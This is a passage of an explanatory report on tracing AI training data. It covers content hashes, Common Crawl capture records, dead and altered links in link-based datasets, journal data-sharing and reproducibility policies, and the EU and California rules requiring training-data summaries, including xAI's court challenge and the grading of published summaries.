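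A DOI can keep working while the content behind it changes. If a publisher corrects an article, its DOI normally leads to the corrected text. Most readers want that version, but an auditor may need the earlier one.

Versioned identifiers are one solution. Zenodo, for example, gives each version of a dataset its own DOI and the dataset as a whole another. A scientist can then cite exactly the version they used, and readers can still find the latest one. This depends on the repository keeping the old files unaltered.

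Content hashes let other people check. Suppose the figure that the council corrected on its flood defences page was the height of a wall, first given as 2 metres and then as 3. To keep the example small, imagine a file that holds only that one digit. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns a file of any size into 64 characters, which for these two files begin as follows:

| Content of the file | Start of its SHA-256 hash |
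|---|---|
| 2 | d4735e3a265e16ee |
| 3 | 4e07408562bedb8b |

The two hashes look unrelated although only one character has changed, and the same would happen if someone changed one character in a book. Anyone with the original hash can compute the hash of their own copy and compare the two. If the hashes match, the files are the same for all practical purposes, because nobody knows a feasible way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash.

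A mismatch is harder to interpret, because it shows that something changed but not what changed or whether it mattered. Adding an invisible space to the end of the file would change the hash as completely as changing the wall's height. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, point out that websites often resize or re-encode their images, which breaks the match even though the pictures look the same. Perceptual hashes tolerate such changes, but someone can deliberately alter an image without changing its perceptual hash.

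A hash can only reveal changes to the data it covers. LAION-5B is a large public dataset of image links and captions, and Carlini and colleagues note that its makers released hashes of each link and caption. These would reveal an edited caption, but they would not reveal that someone had replaced the image at the link.

A hash does not show where a lost file is or who wrote it. A developer who alters a file can also calculate a new hash for it, so an auditor can rely on a hash only if it is recorded somewhere the developer cannot change it unnoticed. A hash tree can combine the hashes of billions of documents into one, so only that one has to be recorded this way.

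### How to identify one capture of a web page

A URL alone does not show which version of the council's page a model was trained on. The capture time narrows it down a lot, but a server can send different content to different visitors at the same moment, as Klein and Balakireva's results suggest. A hash identifies the text the crawler received, but not where it came from, because identical text can appear at many addresses. An auditor therefore needs the URL, the capture time and the hash.

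Idahl, Astappiev and colleagues (2026), in *RefinedGAW*, show that developers can keep this information at scale. They built a text dataset from 26 crawls of German academic websites between 2012 and 2025. They extracted text from the web pages to get 786 million documents, then used hashes to reduce these to 111 million unique texts. For each text, they kept a summary of the URLs and times at which crawlers had captured it, along with links to different texts from the same URL. About 32% of the unique texts appeared in more than one crawl. Ordinary deduplication would have kept one copy of each and discarded the record of its other captures.

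Their hashes cover the extracted text, not the original page. This makes sense for deduplication, but a new version of the extraction software could change the hash even if the page hasn't changed. A full record would include a hash of the page as the crawler received it, a hash of the extracted text, and the name and version of the extraction software.

Common Crawl supplies most of what is necessary for the original page. It publishes its crawls as separate snapshots and stores the captures in WARC files, a standard format for web archives that Idahl and colleagues' source crawls also use. The WARC files and the index that comes with each snapshot hold these details for a captured page:

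| Detail | What it identifies |
|---|---|
| Snapshot name, such as CC-MAIN-2024-10 | The crawl, by year and week |
| URL | The address that the crawler requested |
| Capture time | When the crawler fetched the page, to the second |
| Digest | The content, by its hash |
| File name, position and length | Where the capture sits in the archive |

With the last of these, an auditor can download one capture without fetching the rest of the snapshot, which runs to many terabytes. The digest uses SHA-1, an older hash function for which researchers have constructed two different files with the same hash. It is good enough to reveal accidental changes, but a developer who expects a dispute should also calculate a SHA-256 hash.

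This makes pages from Common Crawl some of the easiest training data to trace, if the developer keeps the details. Ettinger and colleagues drew on 104 snapshots for Olmo 3, so a popular page could have been in the starting material dozens of times in slightly different forms. If a developer names Common Crawl but not the snapshots, an auditor has to guess which snapshot a page came from. The archive, like a DOI, also depends on an organisation continuing to host it.

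### Datasets that consist of links

Some developers publish a list of links instead of the data. Carlini and colleagues give storage costs, privacy and copyright as the usual reasons. In a typical case, described in *LAION-5B* (2022), developers extracted 5.8 billion image links and their captions from Common Crawl and released them without the images. Anyone who wants to train on the dataset has to download the images from the original websites.

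Some links of this kind stop working within a few years. *Towards More Realistic Membership Inference Attacks on Large Diffusion Models* (2023) found that about 10% of the LAION-5B links tested were dead. The researchers therefore could not be certain which images the Stable Diffusion image generator had trained on, even though they had the list. CommonPool, from the DataComp project, is a similar list whose links all worked in March 2023. When researchers tried 12.6 million of them in April 2025 for *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025), 21.4% failed.

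About 38% of the web pages that existed in 2013 were no longer accessible a decade later, according to a Pew Research finding cited in *Public Domain 12M* (2024), a paper on an image dataset. A text corpus published as a list of URLs would presumably lose pages in the same way.

The losses are also uneven across websites. In the CommonPool test, several sites had lost all their images, mostly because the whole site no longer loaded. Two teams that download the same list a year apart will therefore train on different data, and the later team may miss some sources completely.

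A file that has changed since it was listed still downloads normally, without the error that a dead link returns. Carlini and colleagues compared images from LAION-400M, an earlier list of 408 million links, with measurements from its release in November 2021. By August 2022 they had found 183 million modified images. Their test was sensitive, so many of the changes may be as trivial as a new size, and they found no sign of malicious replacement. But anyone who downloaded the list that August had no exact way to tell which images had changed, because its makers had not saved the original files or published hashes of them.

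Of 13 link-based datasets that Carlini and colleagues list, 11 came without cryptographic hashes of the content. The other two included hashes, but almost all the programs people used to download those datasets ignored them. After the team contacted the maintainers, they added the recommended checks to six of the ten datasets in the original study.

Hashes would show which files have changed, but recovering the old versions requires an archived copy. *Public Domain 12M* stores the images themselves for this reason, which is allowed because they are in the public domain. Most web text is under copyright, and some owners have deliberately taken theirs down. In the CommonPool test, 19% of the download errors came from servers that refused permission. A developer could respect such a withdrawal by deleting the text and keeping only its URL, capture time and hash. An auditor who obtained a copy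 elsewhere could then confirm that it was the same text, but without a copy nobody could find out what the page had contained.

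## Which repository rules let outsiders check published results?

An auditor needs a copy of a file to check it against a hash. Scientific journals have tried two kinds of rule to help outsiders get the data behind a paper. Many require a data availability statement, a short section in which the authors explain where the data is and who may have it. Fewer require authors to deposit their data and code, which someone then checks. Authors nearly always write a statement when they have to, but readers who then try to get the data often get nothing. Checked deposits do much better, though most of the evidence for them comes from economics, management and political science.

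### What authors write when a journal requires a statement

The open access publisher PLOS began requiring data availability statements in March 2014. It told authors to make all the data behind their findings available, with rare exceptions, and "strongly recommended" a public repository. *Data sharing in PLOS ONE* (Federer, Belter and colleagues, 2018) classified 47,593 statements from the publisher's largest journal. Only 18.2% named a repository or another specific source. In about 71%, authors said the data were in the paper, its supplementary files or both, and 15,128 papers used an identical sentence to say so. A paper usually contains only summaries, such as averages, which aren't enough to repeat an analysis.

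Some statements that did point elsewhere were useless because they gave the entry numbers of gene sequences without naming the database, or named a repository without identifying the dataset. One paper appeared with "XXX" in place of the database and entry numbers, and Federer and colleagues found the placeholder still there when they wrote. They recommend that editors or reviewers check the statements.

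The effect of a requirement is easiest to see in dentistry. Rakkani, van der Aa and colleagues (2026), in *Data Availability Statements of Publications in Journals*, examined 998 papers from 20 dental journals, some of which required a statement:

| What the authors wrote | Statement required (434 papers) | Statement not required (564 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| No statement | 2.5% | 87.1% |
| Data available from the authors on reasonable request | 79.7% | 10.1% |
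| Link to a repository | 6.2% | 0.5% |
| Data in the paper or its supplementary files | 3.7% | 0.9% |
| Data cannot be shared | 3.7% | 0.7% |
| Other | 4.1% | 0.7% |

The rule led almost every author to write a statement, and four out of five offered to answer requests by email. Papers with statements were also more likely to have funding and to appear in frequently cited journals, but these differences could hardly explain the gap between 97.5% and 12.9%. The rule had much less effect on deposits, since only 27 of the 434 papers linked to a repository.

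A rule that requires open data seems to have more effect. *A descriptive analysis of the data availability statements accompanying medRxiv preprints* (McGuinness and Sheppard, 2021) compared statements for the same medical papers before and after journal publication. When the journal required authors to share data openly, the proportion of statements that described open data rose from 33% to 61%. In other journals, it rose from 20% to 22%. The higher starting figure suggests that authors who already plan to share are somewhat more likely to choose strict journals, but this can't explain why the same papers became more open. The groups were small (57 and 94 papers), and the researchers did not check authors' claims that the data was in the paper or its supplement.

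### What happens when somebody asks for the data

For *Empirical Study of Data Sharing by Authors Publishing in PLoS Journals* (2009), Savage and Vickers tested authors' promises to share by requesting the data behind ten papers in two PLOS medical journals, which already made sharing a condition of publication. They received one dataset. Four authors refused. Vickers, who sat on the editorial board of another PLOS journal, reminded them of the policy, but none changed their mind. One of the four had first cited a lack of time, but when Vickers offered to wait, the author replied that it was simply too much work.

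Ten requests are too few to give a reliable sharing rate, but they help explain why data can be hard to get. Some authors had changed jobs and lost control of the data, or their email addresses no longer worked. Others had never prepared the data for a stranger to use. The author who shared sent a well-annotated file within hours of agreeing on which variables Savage and Vickers needed.

Rowhani-Farid and Barnett (2016), in *Has open data arrived at the British Medical Journal (BMJ)*, had similar trouble with a larger sample. In 50 of 157 papers, the authors had indicated that their data was available. The researchers obtained seven datasets, 14% of those 50 and 4.5% of the whole sample. They did better with clinical trials, which the journal's sharing policy covered, and got data for 5 of the 21 trials whose authors had offered it. Half of the 16 authors who replied to an email raised conditions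 that their statements had not mentioned, such as signing a contract, paying a fee or visiting the university to use the data. One refused because the research question did not seem reasonable.

The largest of these tests is *Many researchers were not compliant with their published data sharing statement* (2022). Gabelica, Bojčić and Puljak requested the data behind 1,792 papers whose authors had promised in print to share it. Of these authors, 6.8% sent the data and the rest refused or never replied. Some of them might have been more helpful to a colleague with a scientific question than to a team testing compliance, but an auditor's request would look much more like the compliance test.

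Requiring a data-sharing statement may not change what outsiders can obtain. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors began requiring these statements in reports of clinical trials in 2018. *Data Sharing and Reanalyses Among Randomized Clinical Trials Published in Surgical Journals* reports that researchers sought data from 65 trials published before this rule and 65 published after it, and obtained data from two trials in each group. Only 11 of the later trials had a statement, so journals had barely enforced the rule. Five of the statements offered data on request, but none of the five led to any correspondence.

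### Declared and actual availability

*Prevalence and predictors of data and code sharing* (Hamilton, Hong and colleagues, 2023) combines 105 earlier studies covering 2.1 million medical articles. It estimates that between 2016 and 2021 authors declared their data public in 8% of papers, while researchers who checked could find it in 2%. These figures come from overlapping but different sets of studies, so they can't be used to calculate the exact share of false declarations. Private requests for data succeeded between 0% and 37% of the time. Declarations rose from about 4% of papers in 2014 to 9% in 2020, with no clear rise in the data people could actually get.

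The results also varied with the journal's policy:

| Journal's policy on data | Authors declared public data | Researchers could find it |
|---|---|---|
| No policy | 17% | 4% |
| Encourages sharing | 17% | 8% |
| Requires sharing | 65% | 33% |

Each figure comes from only two to six studies, and the plausible range for the 33% is 5% to 69%. Compliance at individual journals with mandatory policies ranged from 0% to 100%. A requirement probably helps, but these studies can't show by how much. Hamilton and colleagues recommend that policy makers audit compliance periodically and step up enforcement where compliance is poor.

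The type of data may matter as much as the policy. Researchers found public data for an estimated 57% of papers that used genetic sequences, compared with 1% of papers on clinical trials. Even in journals without a policy, the estimate for sequence data was 46%, though based on only two studies. Geneticists have long had GenBank and similar repositories, and they routinely deposit sequences there when they publish.

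Where authors put their data also affects whether anyone can find it. Vorland, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *An assessment of data and code sharing in research*, checked 400 papers funded by the Nathan Shock Centers, a US network for research on the biology of ageing. Half had no data availability statement. In 195 papers the authors claimed that their data was public, and the team found measurements for individual subjects for 63% of them. The team found these measurements for 90% of the papers whose authors named a repository, 40% of those whose authors pointed to supplementary files, and none of those whose authors said the data was in the paper itself.

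These figures probably overstate how well authors shared their data, because Vorland and colleagues counted any raw data as a success, even if it was incomplete. They also counted personal websites as repositories. One site that authors had cited for their code had lost its domain name, and the address now led to an advertisement with lewd images. Still, the results cast doubt on the PLOS ONE statements, most of which pointed to the paper or its supplement, which seems to be the least useful answer for an outsider.

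Some fields do better. Torres-Pasillas, Luna-García and colleagues (2026), in *Metabolomic datasets in COVID-19 research*, looked for data from studies of small molecules in patients' blood and other samples. In 114 papers, researchers claimed to have made their data available, and the team found it for 96 of them. But only 39 of the 110 public datasets the team eventually identified included raw instrument output. The rest held processed results, so an outsider could check the later steps of the analysis but not the earlier ones.

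Outsiders may find a file but be unable to use it, especially when its metadata is poor. *How Often Do Cancer Researchers Make Their Data and Code Available* (2022) reports on 306 cancer papers. Authors declared public data in 59 of them, and the study confirmed this for 49. Only one dataset passed the study's checks for compliance with key FAIR principles.

### What checking a deposit achieves

Requiring deposits without checking them has a poor record. The *Journal of Money, Credit and Banking* was one of the first economics journals to require data. Fišar, Greiner and colleagues (2024) report in *Reproducibility in Management Science* that when researchers examined the first 54 studies under the journal's policy, eight had enough material to attempt a check, and four of those could be reproduced without major problems. A later team examined 186 of the journal's articles from 1996 to 2002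 and reproduced 7.5% of them.

*Management Science*, a leading business journal, took a stricter approach in 2019. It began requiring authors of accepted papers to submit a replication package, which contains the data, the code and instructions for using them. Volunteer editors check that each package is complete and try to run the code, but they don't compare its output with the paper. Fišar and colleagues recruited hundreds of researchers to do that comparison, using only what the authors had supplied. Their test was whether the same code and data gave the same results, which is called computational reproducibility:

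| Articles | Fully or largely reproduced |
|---|---|
| Before the policy, all 332 articles | 6.6% |
| Before the policy, the 40 with a voluntary package | 55% |
| After the policy, all 419 articles | 67.5% |
| After the policy, where reviewers had the data and could run the software | 95.3% |

Most of the improvement came from authors supplying packages that reviewers could check. Before the policy, only 12% of authors did so. The team searched authors' websites and repositories for materials from 50 of the papers without a package and found none. Among papers with a package, the rise from 55% to 67.5% could have been due to chance.

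Fišar and colleagues do not claim the policy caused the whole change. Attitudes to sharing may have shifted over the same period, and older code may have stopped working as software changed. When two reviewers assessed the same article, the team used the more favourable verdict. Using the less favourable one would lower the 95.3% only to 91.4%.

In 88% of the cases where reviewers failed, they lacked access to some of the data, often because it was confidential or came from a commercial database. Code was missing in 13% and documentation was inadequate in 7%. Some articles had more than one problem. Only 4% failed mainly because the results differed from those in the paper. An auditor in this field is therefore much more likely to be unable to check a result than to find it wrong.

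The American Economic Association goes further than *Management Science*. Under its *Data and Code Availability Policy*, a data editor checks whether results are reproducible before a paper receives final acceptance. The editor is a paid employee with a budget for assistants. According to the AEA Data Editor, the team has handled about 2,791 manuscripts since 2018 and written 4,470 reports on them. It now handles about 400 articles a year, and most need no more than two rounds. These numbers show that a journal can run such checks routinely, but they don't measure how many errors the checks have caught.

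### Why data alone is often not enough

Many scientists share their data without the code they used to analyse it. *Analytical code sharing practices in biomedical research* covers 204 papers with original analyses, of which 39.7% came with data only and 29.9% with both data and code. Hamilton and colleagues put the rate of public code sharing in medicine below 0.5%.

Suppose a paper reports that a drug lowered blood pressure by 6 points, and its authors deposit the readings of all 500 patients. An outsider uses the readings to calculate an average drop of 4 points. The authors may have left out patients who missed a visit, adjusted for age or made a mistake, but the outsider can't tell which from the data. The code would show what they did, but it may depend on a library, a package of ready-made functions, that has changed since the authors used it. The outsider also needs a record of the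 environment, meaning the software and versions the authors used, and of the order in which to run the files.

Data alone can be enough to check a result when the analysis is simple and the paper describes it well. Fišar and colleagues cite a project in which researchers had the data but not the code for 46 psychology articles and still reproduced 70% of 232 statistical tests. They also cite a study in which researchers reproduced 37% of 203 economics papers, but only 14% when starting from the raw data. The lower figure suggests that the early steps, in which researchers clean and combine their data, are especially hard to check.

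In *A large-scale study on research code quality and execution*, Trisovic, Lau and colleagues (2022) tested whether the code researchers share runs. They downloaded 2,109 replication packages from Harvard Dataverse, a repository used heavily by social scientists, and tried to run every file written in R, a free statistics language. They tried each file on a clean computer with three versions of R and counted it as a success if it finished without an error in at least one.

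About three-quarters of the files failed. The team then used a program to make simple repairs, such as removing references to folders on the author's computer and installing missing libraries. This lowered the failure rate to 60% by the article's counts, though its abstract gives 56%. These rates exclude roughly half the files, which exceeded the time limit. The test was also harsh in one respect, because the program couldn't determine which file to run first.

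Many of the remaining errors involved libraries that were missing or had the wrong version. R has tools that record these versions automatically, but the team found signs of one such tool, renv, in only two packages, and found no use of R's libraries for tracking provenance. More than half of the packages included some documentation, so many authors had tried to explain their work without recording the information needed to rerun it.

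Files from journals with stricter policies ran more often. The best results came from three political science journals, including the *American Journal of Political Science*, which verifies that each package reproduces the paper's results. This is an association across a handful of journals, and a file that runs can still give the wrong answer. When Trisovic and colleagues compared one package's output with the authors' own logs, they found small differences in the decimals, possibly because a library was no longer available.

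An auditor of a training corpus would face the same difficulty. To verify a claim about how the developer filtered web pages, the auditor would need the unfiltered pages, the exact filter software and the finished corpus, because nobody could work out the filtering rules from the surviving documents alone. Repeating the training would usually cost too much, but an auditor could rerun the filters on a sample of pages.

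### Cost, privacy and controlled access

*Rates and predictors of data and code sharing* (Hamilton, Fraser and colleagues, 2021) lists several reasons that earlier research identified for scientists not depositing data, including patients' privacy, commercial licences, the time and money needed to prepare files, and fears that others will misuse the data or publish from it first. Strict rules may also drive authors away. Federer and colleagues cite two surveys in which about a quarter of researchers said they would avoid journals with data sharing policies.

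Preparing data takes real work, but much of that work comes from leaving the job until somebody asks. Savage and Vickers argue that authors should deposit a dataset when they publish, while they still have it and know what it means. They suggest delaying its release to protect authors who plan further papers. Checking a deposit can be fairly quick. The median reviewer for *Management Science* took four hours, though this doesn't include the authors' time.

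Privacy is harder to deal with. Hamilton and colleagues found that researchers who studied people were 56% less likely to make their data public than those who did not. Habit may explain part of this gap, since Hamilton and colleagues also cite a comparison in which forensic researchers shared human genetic data 90% of the time and medical researchers shared the same kinds of data 64% of the time. But some medical and business data can't be published safely or legally, and Fišar and colleagues think it would be unrealistic for a journal in their field to accept only papers with open data.

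Alternatively, a controlled-access repository can hold the data and let approved users in, often under conditions on what they may do. Unlike with sharing on request, an organisation decides who gets access and can keep doing so after the authors move or retire. UK Biobank, which holds health data on volunteers, invites all "bona fide researchers" to apply. McGuinness and Sheppard looked at the 22 papers without open data in journals that required it and found that most used data from a central repository with controlled access.

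Authors can publish their code even when access to their data is controlled. *OpenSAFELY* describes a platform for research on British patients' electronic health records, where sharing code is part of the normal workflow. By January 2024, teams from 11 organisations had completed 59 papers with it, and all of them had shared their code. A reader can inspect how each team selected and analysed patients without seeing anybody's records, although rerunning the analysis still requires access to the platform.

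Getting approval to use a dataset takes time, and whoever grants it can refuse. Rowhani-Farid and Barnett did not pursue datasets that required a separate application, because applying would have taken too long and might have failed. Fišar and colleagues warn that a company that controls access to its data may have a conflict of interest when somebody wants to check a result. An outsider who wants to test an unwelcome claim will have a harder time getting access than a researcher whose project the company likes.

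*Management Science* lets authors withhold data they cannot share, but expects a detailed description of its provenance and how they built the dataset. It also encourages them to include log files, which record the output of the code. Of the articles that reviewers could not verify, they judged 60% to be consistent with such logs. This is useful but limited evidence, because the authors produce the logs themselves.

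The American Economic Association has a stronger procedure, in which an outsider who can get access to the confidential data repeats the analysis. Its *Policy and Protocol on Third-Party Verifications* requires this replicator to work only from the authors' deposited files and written instructions, and to accept no code or advice directly from the authors. The replicator also judges whether someone unfamiliar with the data could find and access it from those instructions, then reports to the data editor. Readers never see the data, but they no longer have to rely on the authors' word alone. Even when the editors grant an exception to the rules, the authors must tell the data editor where the data came from.

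## What do AI developers disclose about their training data now?

Economists who cannot share their data must still tell the American Economic Association where it came from. AI developers had no comparable legal duty until August 2025, when the EU began requiring a public summary of the content used to train each general-purpose model. A similar duty took effect in California in January 2026. These laws have produced dozens of documents that would probably not exist otherwise, but the largest developers' summaries are too vague for readers to identify which web pages, or even which snapshots of the web, were used.

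### Voluntary documentation

Researchers designed forms for documenting datasets long before any law required them. In *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues proposed that every dataset come with a document like the ones that accompany electronic components. The dataset's makers would explain why they built it, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned the data, what people should use it for and who will maintain it. Researchers at Google later proposed a similar format, data cards. Both formats rely on the makers to answer completely and honestly, and neither gives outsiders a way to check the answers.

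The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers and lawyers, showed in 2023 how unreliable such descriptions can be. The group audited more than 1,800 text datasets, most of them used for fine-tuning, and traced their licences back to the original creators. Popular hosting sites omitted the licence for more than 70% of the datasets, and the group reported an error rate of more than 50%, presumably among the licences that the sites did list. A developer who relied on these sites could therefore report the wrong licence without knowing it.

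Datasheets and data cards are mostly prose, which software cannot easily search or compare. Croissant, a format that the industry consortium MLCommons released in 2024, puts the description in a file that programs can read. It has fields for the dataset's creators, licence and files, and it can include a content hash for each file. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face generate Croissant files automatically, but these files copy whatever licence the uploader entered, even if it is wrong.

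Developers also publish thousands of models adapted from other models, and tracing one of these starts with identifying its parent model. *Visible but Not Yet Curatable* (Lu, Qian and Jin, 2026) examined 2,214 papers about small or adapted models, along with 191,375 model pages on Hugging Face, to see whether a librarian could use the public records to identify, cite and preserve each model. About 91% of the papers contained at least one useful clue, but only 18.1% combined usable evidence of the parent model with released files such as code or model weights. Only 6.1% also clearly linked the released files to the paper.

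The parent model was often the hardest part to establish. When experts reviewed 200 of the claims about parentage, they could confirm the model family in 79% of cases but a single specific parent in only 28%. Models in the same family can have very different training data, so the family name may not lead an auditor to the right corpus. The sample was targeted, so these percentages don't describe Hugging Face as a whole.

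The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores large developers out of 100 on how much they disclose about their main models. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in the December 2025 edition, partly because the team changed the indicators and added companies. IBM scored 95, far above the rest, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Training data was one of the areas where companies disclosed least.

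### What the EU summary must contain

The EU's AI Act requires a "sufficiently detailed" summary from anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the European market, including developers of open models. The form is fixed by the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025):

| Section of the template | What the developer must state |
|---|---|
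| 1. General information | The developer, the model versions covered, any earlier model they build on and the date of release; for each medium (text, images and so on), a broad size range and the types of content; languages and the date of the newest data |
| 2.1 Public datasets | A name and link for each large dataset, and a general description of the others |
| 2.2 Private datasets from other parties | For data licensed from rightsholders, only whether there is any and in which media; for other private data, the names if they are already public, and otherwise a general description |
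| 2.3 Crawled data | The crawlers' names, purposes and behaviour, the months of collection, the types of website, and a list of the main domains |
| 2.4 User data | Whether the developer trained on users' conversations with its models or on data from its other products, and which products |
| 2.5 Synthetic data | The models that generated it, with links to their summaries where these exist |
| 2.6 Other sources | A description of anything else, such as digitised books or examples labeled by paid workers |
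| 3. Data processing | Steps taken to respect copyright owners' opt-outs and to remove illegal content |

A public dataset is "large" if it makes up more than 3% of all public data in the same medium. For crawled data, developers must list the top 10% of domains by amount of content taken. Small and medium-sized companies can instead list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

The summary covers every stage of training, including the later stages that shape a model's manner and values. But the template has no field for the stage at which the developer used each source. An auditor could learn that a model was trained on a collection of forum posts, but not whether those posts were a small part of pretraining or examples of how to behave.

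The size ranges are also very wide. For text, the options are under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and over 10 trillion. Olmo 3's final mix of 5.93 trillion tokens would fall in the same range as a corpus of 2 billion, which is almost 3,000 times smaller. The Commission left out the exact mix to protect trade secrets and because the Act calls for a summary that is comprehensive in scope but not technically detailed.

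Many of the template's other limits make more sense for copyright than for tracing behaviour. The Commission asks for little about licensed data because the rightsholders who signed the contracts already know about it. That doesn't help an auditor who wants to know whether a model's political leanings came from a licensed newspaper archive. The questions on processing cover illegal content and opt-outs but explicitly exclude data selection meant to make a model more capable, so developers would not have to include filter rules like those in *CuraWeb* in the summary.

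The template also treats Common Crawl's snapshots as public datasets, so a developer who uses them instead of crawling the web itself doesn't have to list any domains. The town council with the flood defences page could not learn from such a summary whether the developer had used its website. Even if the developer had run its own crawler, a small council's site could easily fall outside the top 10%. The Commission recommends that developers answer rightsholders' questions about unlisted domains, but this is voluntary, and an answer about a domain would not show whether a particular page was in the corpus.

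The duty applies to models released since August 2, 2025. Developers of older models have until August 2, 2027, and can leave gaps if they explain why the information is missing or would be disproportionately hard to retrieve. The Commission's AI Office has had the power to enforce the rule since August 2, 2026. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office can check whether a developer has filled in the template correctly and demand corrections, but it will not check whether particular works were in the training data.

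### What California requires

California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013) requires developers of generative AI systems that the public in California can use, including free ones, to post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets. The summary must address twelve topics, which *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) reproduces from the court's ruling on the law. The topics include the sources or owners of the datasets, the number and types of data points, and when the developer collected and first used the data. Developers must also state whether they bought or licensed the datasets, whether the datasets include copyrighted material or personal information, and whether they used synthetic data.

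AB 2013 asks for more than the EU template on one point. Developers must say whether they cleaned, processed or otherwise modified the data, and why. This could in principle reveal some of the filtering decisions that the EU template leaves out. But the twelve topics don't mention crawler names or a list of domains, and developers can give the number of data points as a general range.

*Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the duty began on January 1, 2026 and covers systems released since January 1, 2022. Developers must publish a new disclosure when they substantially update a system, for instance by retraining it. The law exempts some security, aviation and defence systems. It sets no penalty of its own, but the state could probably sue under its general unfair competition law. California's Justice Department has asked for money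 from that law's fund to monitor compliance.

OpenAI's disclosure under the law groups the data for all its systems into a few broad sources, such as public material, data from partners, data from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, and gives a start date of around 2018. xAI's disclosure is similarly broad. An illustrator could learn from either disclosure that the company used public internet data, which they could have guessed, but not whether it used their drawings.

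### xAI's court challenge

xAI, which develops the Grok models, sued to stop California from enforcing AB 2013 against it. In xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), filed on January 16, the company made three constitutional arguments. It said that its choice of datasets is a trade secret, so forced disclosure would take its property without compensation. It said that the state was compelling it to speak, in violation of the First Amendment. And it called the law too vague, since the text does not make clear which systems and datasets it covers or how much detail is enough. xAI also argued that consumers care about how well a model performs, so the main beneficiaries would be rivals who could copy its methods.

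Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law on March 4. Bernal found it hard to believe that no consumer could use information about training data, and gave the example of someone who wants to know whether a model was trained on medical data before relying on it. On whether the law was too vague, Bernal noted that it follows the phrase "high-level summary" with a precise list, and that xAI had easily used the word "dataset" in its own complaint. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes the judge's criticism that xAI relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry.

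The ruling was narrow. Judge Bernal treated the disclosures as commercial speech and applied an intermediate test, which requires the state to show that the law directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary. Bernal saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win under that test, because evidence might show that high-level summaries are of little use to consumers. That argument will be stronger if the summaries turn out to be vague.

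xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), which 28 scholars and civil society groups joined, compares the law to a requirement for ingredient labels and asks for a more lenient test that courts apply to factual disclosures. The Knight First Amendment Institute also argued for a relaxed standard in a brief described in the Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026). The court heard the case on November 18, when Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. It had not published a decision by November 28, according to Popular AI. Developers must still comply in the meantime, and the appeal concerns only whether xAI gets temporary relief, so even a ruling will not settle whether the law is constitutional.

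The two sides disagree most about how much detail the law requires. xAI says that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect. California replies that the law requires general descriptions and that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to publish. If broad categories like those in the existing disclosures are enough, the law puts few secrets at risk but gives an auditor little information. Requiring more detail would make the disclosures more useful but would also strengthen xAI's case.

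### How researchers grade the EU summaries

Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, developed a way to grade the EU summaries for general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. They divided the template into 242 small checks, which they call metrics, such as whether the developer gave its name and whether it gave contact details. An evaluator scores each check as 1, 0.5 or 0, with more weight for important questions such as the details of data sources. The scores feed into a transparency grade, for whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct, and a usefulness grade, for whether people can find, understand and act on it.

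When they looked for summaries in January 2026, they started with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI. They used search engines and AI search tools, and also checked model pages, legal pages and technical reports by hand. They found nothing from any of the six. A wider search turned up four summaries from smaller developers and a file in the repository for Microsoft's Phi-4 model that resembled the template without claiming to be a public summary:

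| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 93% | 97% |
| Bielik v3 11B Instruct | SpeakLeash | 88% | 71% |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87% | 95% |
| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | 83% | 86% |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33% | 25% |

The differences between neighbouring scores are not very reliable. One person scored each document and a second verified the result, so there was no independent second rating. The overall scores also don't match the article's stated method, which is to average the section scores. SmolLM3's section scores for usefulness average about 70%, but its published overall score is 86%. Bielik's average about 83%, but its published overall score is 71%. Recalculating would reverse the order of these two models but would not change the main result, because Phi-4 scores far below the rest either way.

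A developer can also get high grades without disclosing much. Bria received full marks for its private data sources, but it says it trains only on licensed data, about which the template requires hardly any information. Evaluators also can't tell from a summary whether it is true. Bielik lost points because its list of public datasets referred readers to research papers instead of giving the details in the summary. That deduction makes sense for members of the public, who need one readable document, but an auditor might prefer the papers.

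### The count in December 2026

The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, where Blankvoort and Pandit work, has kept searching for summaries. It had found 39 by August 7, five days after enforcement began. By early December, its *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries, and the lab had graded 64 of them. All six developers that had published nothing in January now had at least one summary. The threat of fines probably contributed to this, although developers also released many new models over the same period.

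The lab's letter grades show a large gap between open projects and the biggest companies:

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baguettotron and Monad | Pleias | A+ | A+ |
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | B+ | B+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | C | C |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
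| Muse Spark | Meta | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |

Open projects have an advantage in these grades, because many have already published their datasets or described them in detail. Disclosure may also be less risky for them, since they seldom compete on secret data and face fewer lawsuits over their training data. But size alone doesn't explain the grades, because NVIDIA, a very large company, received a B for the transparency of its Nemotron 3 and 3.5 models. DeepSeek scored poorly even though it publishes its models' weights.

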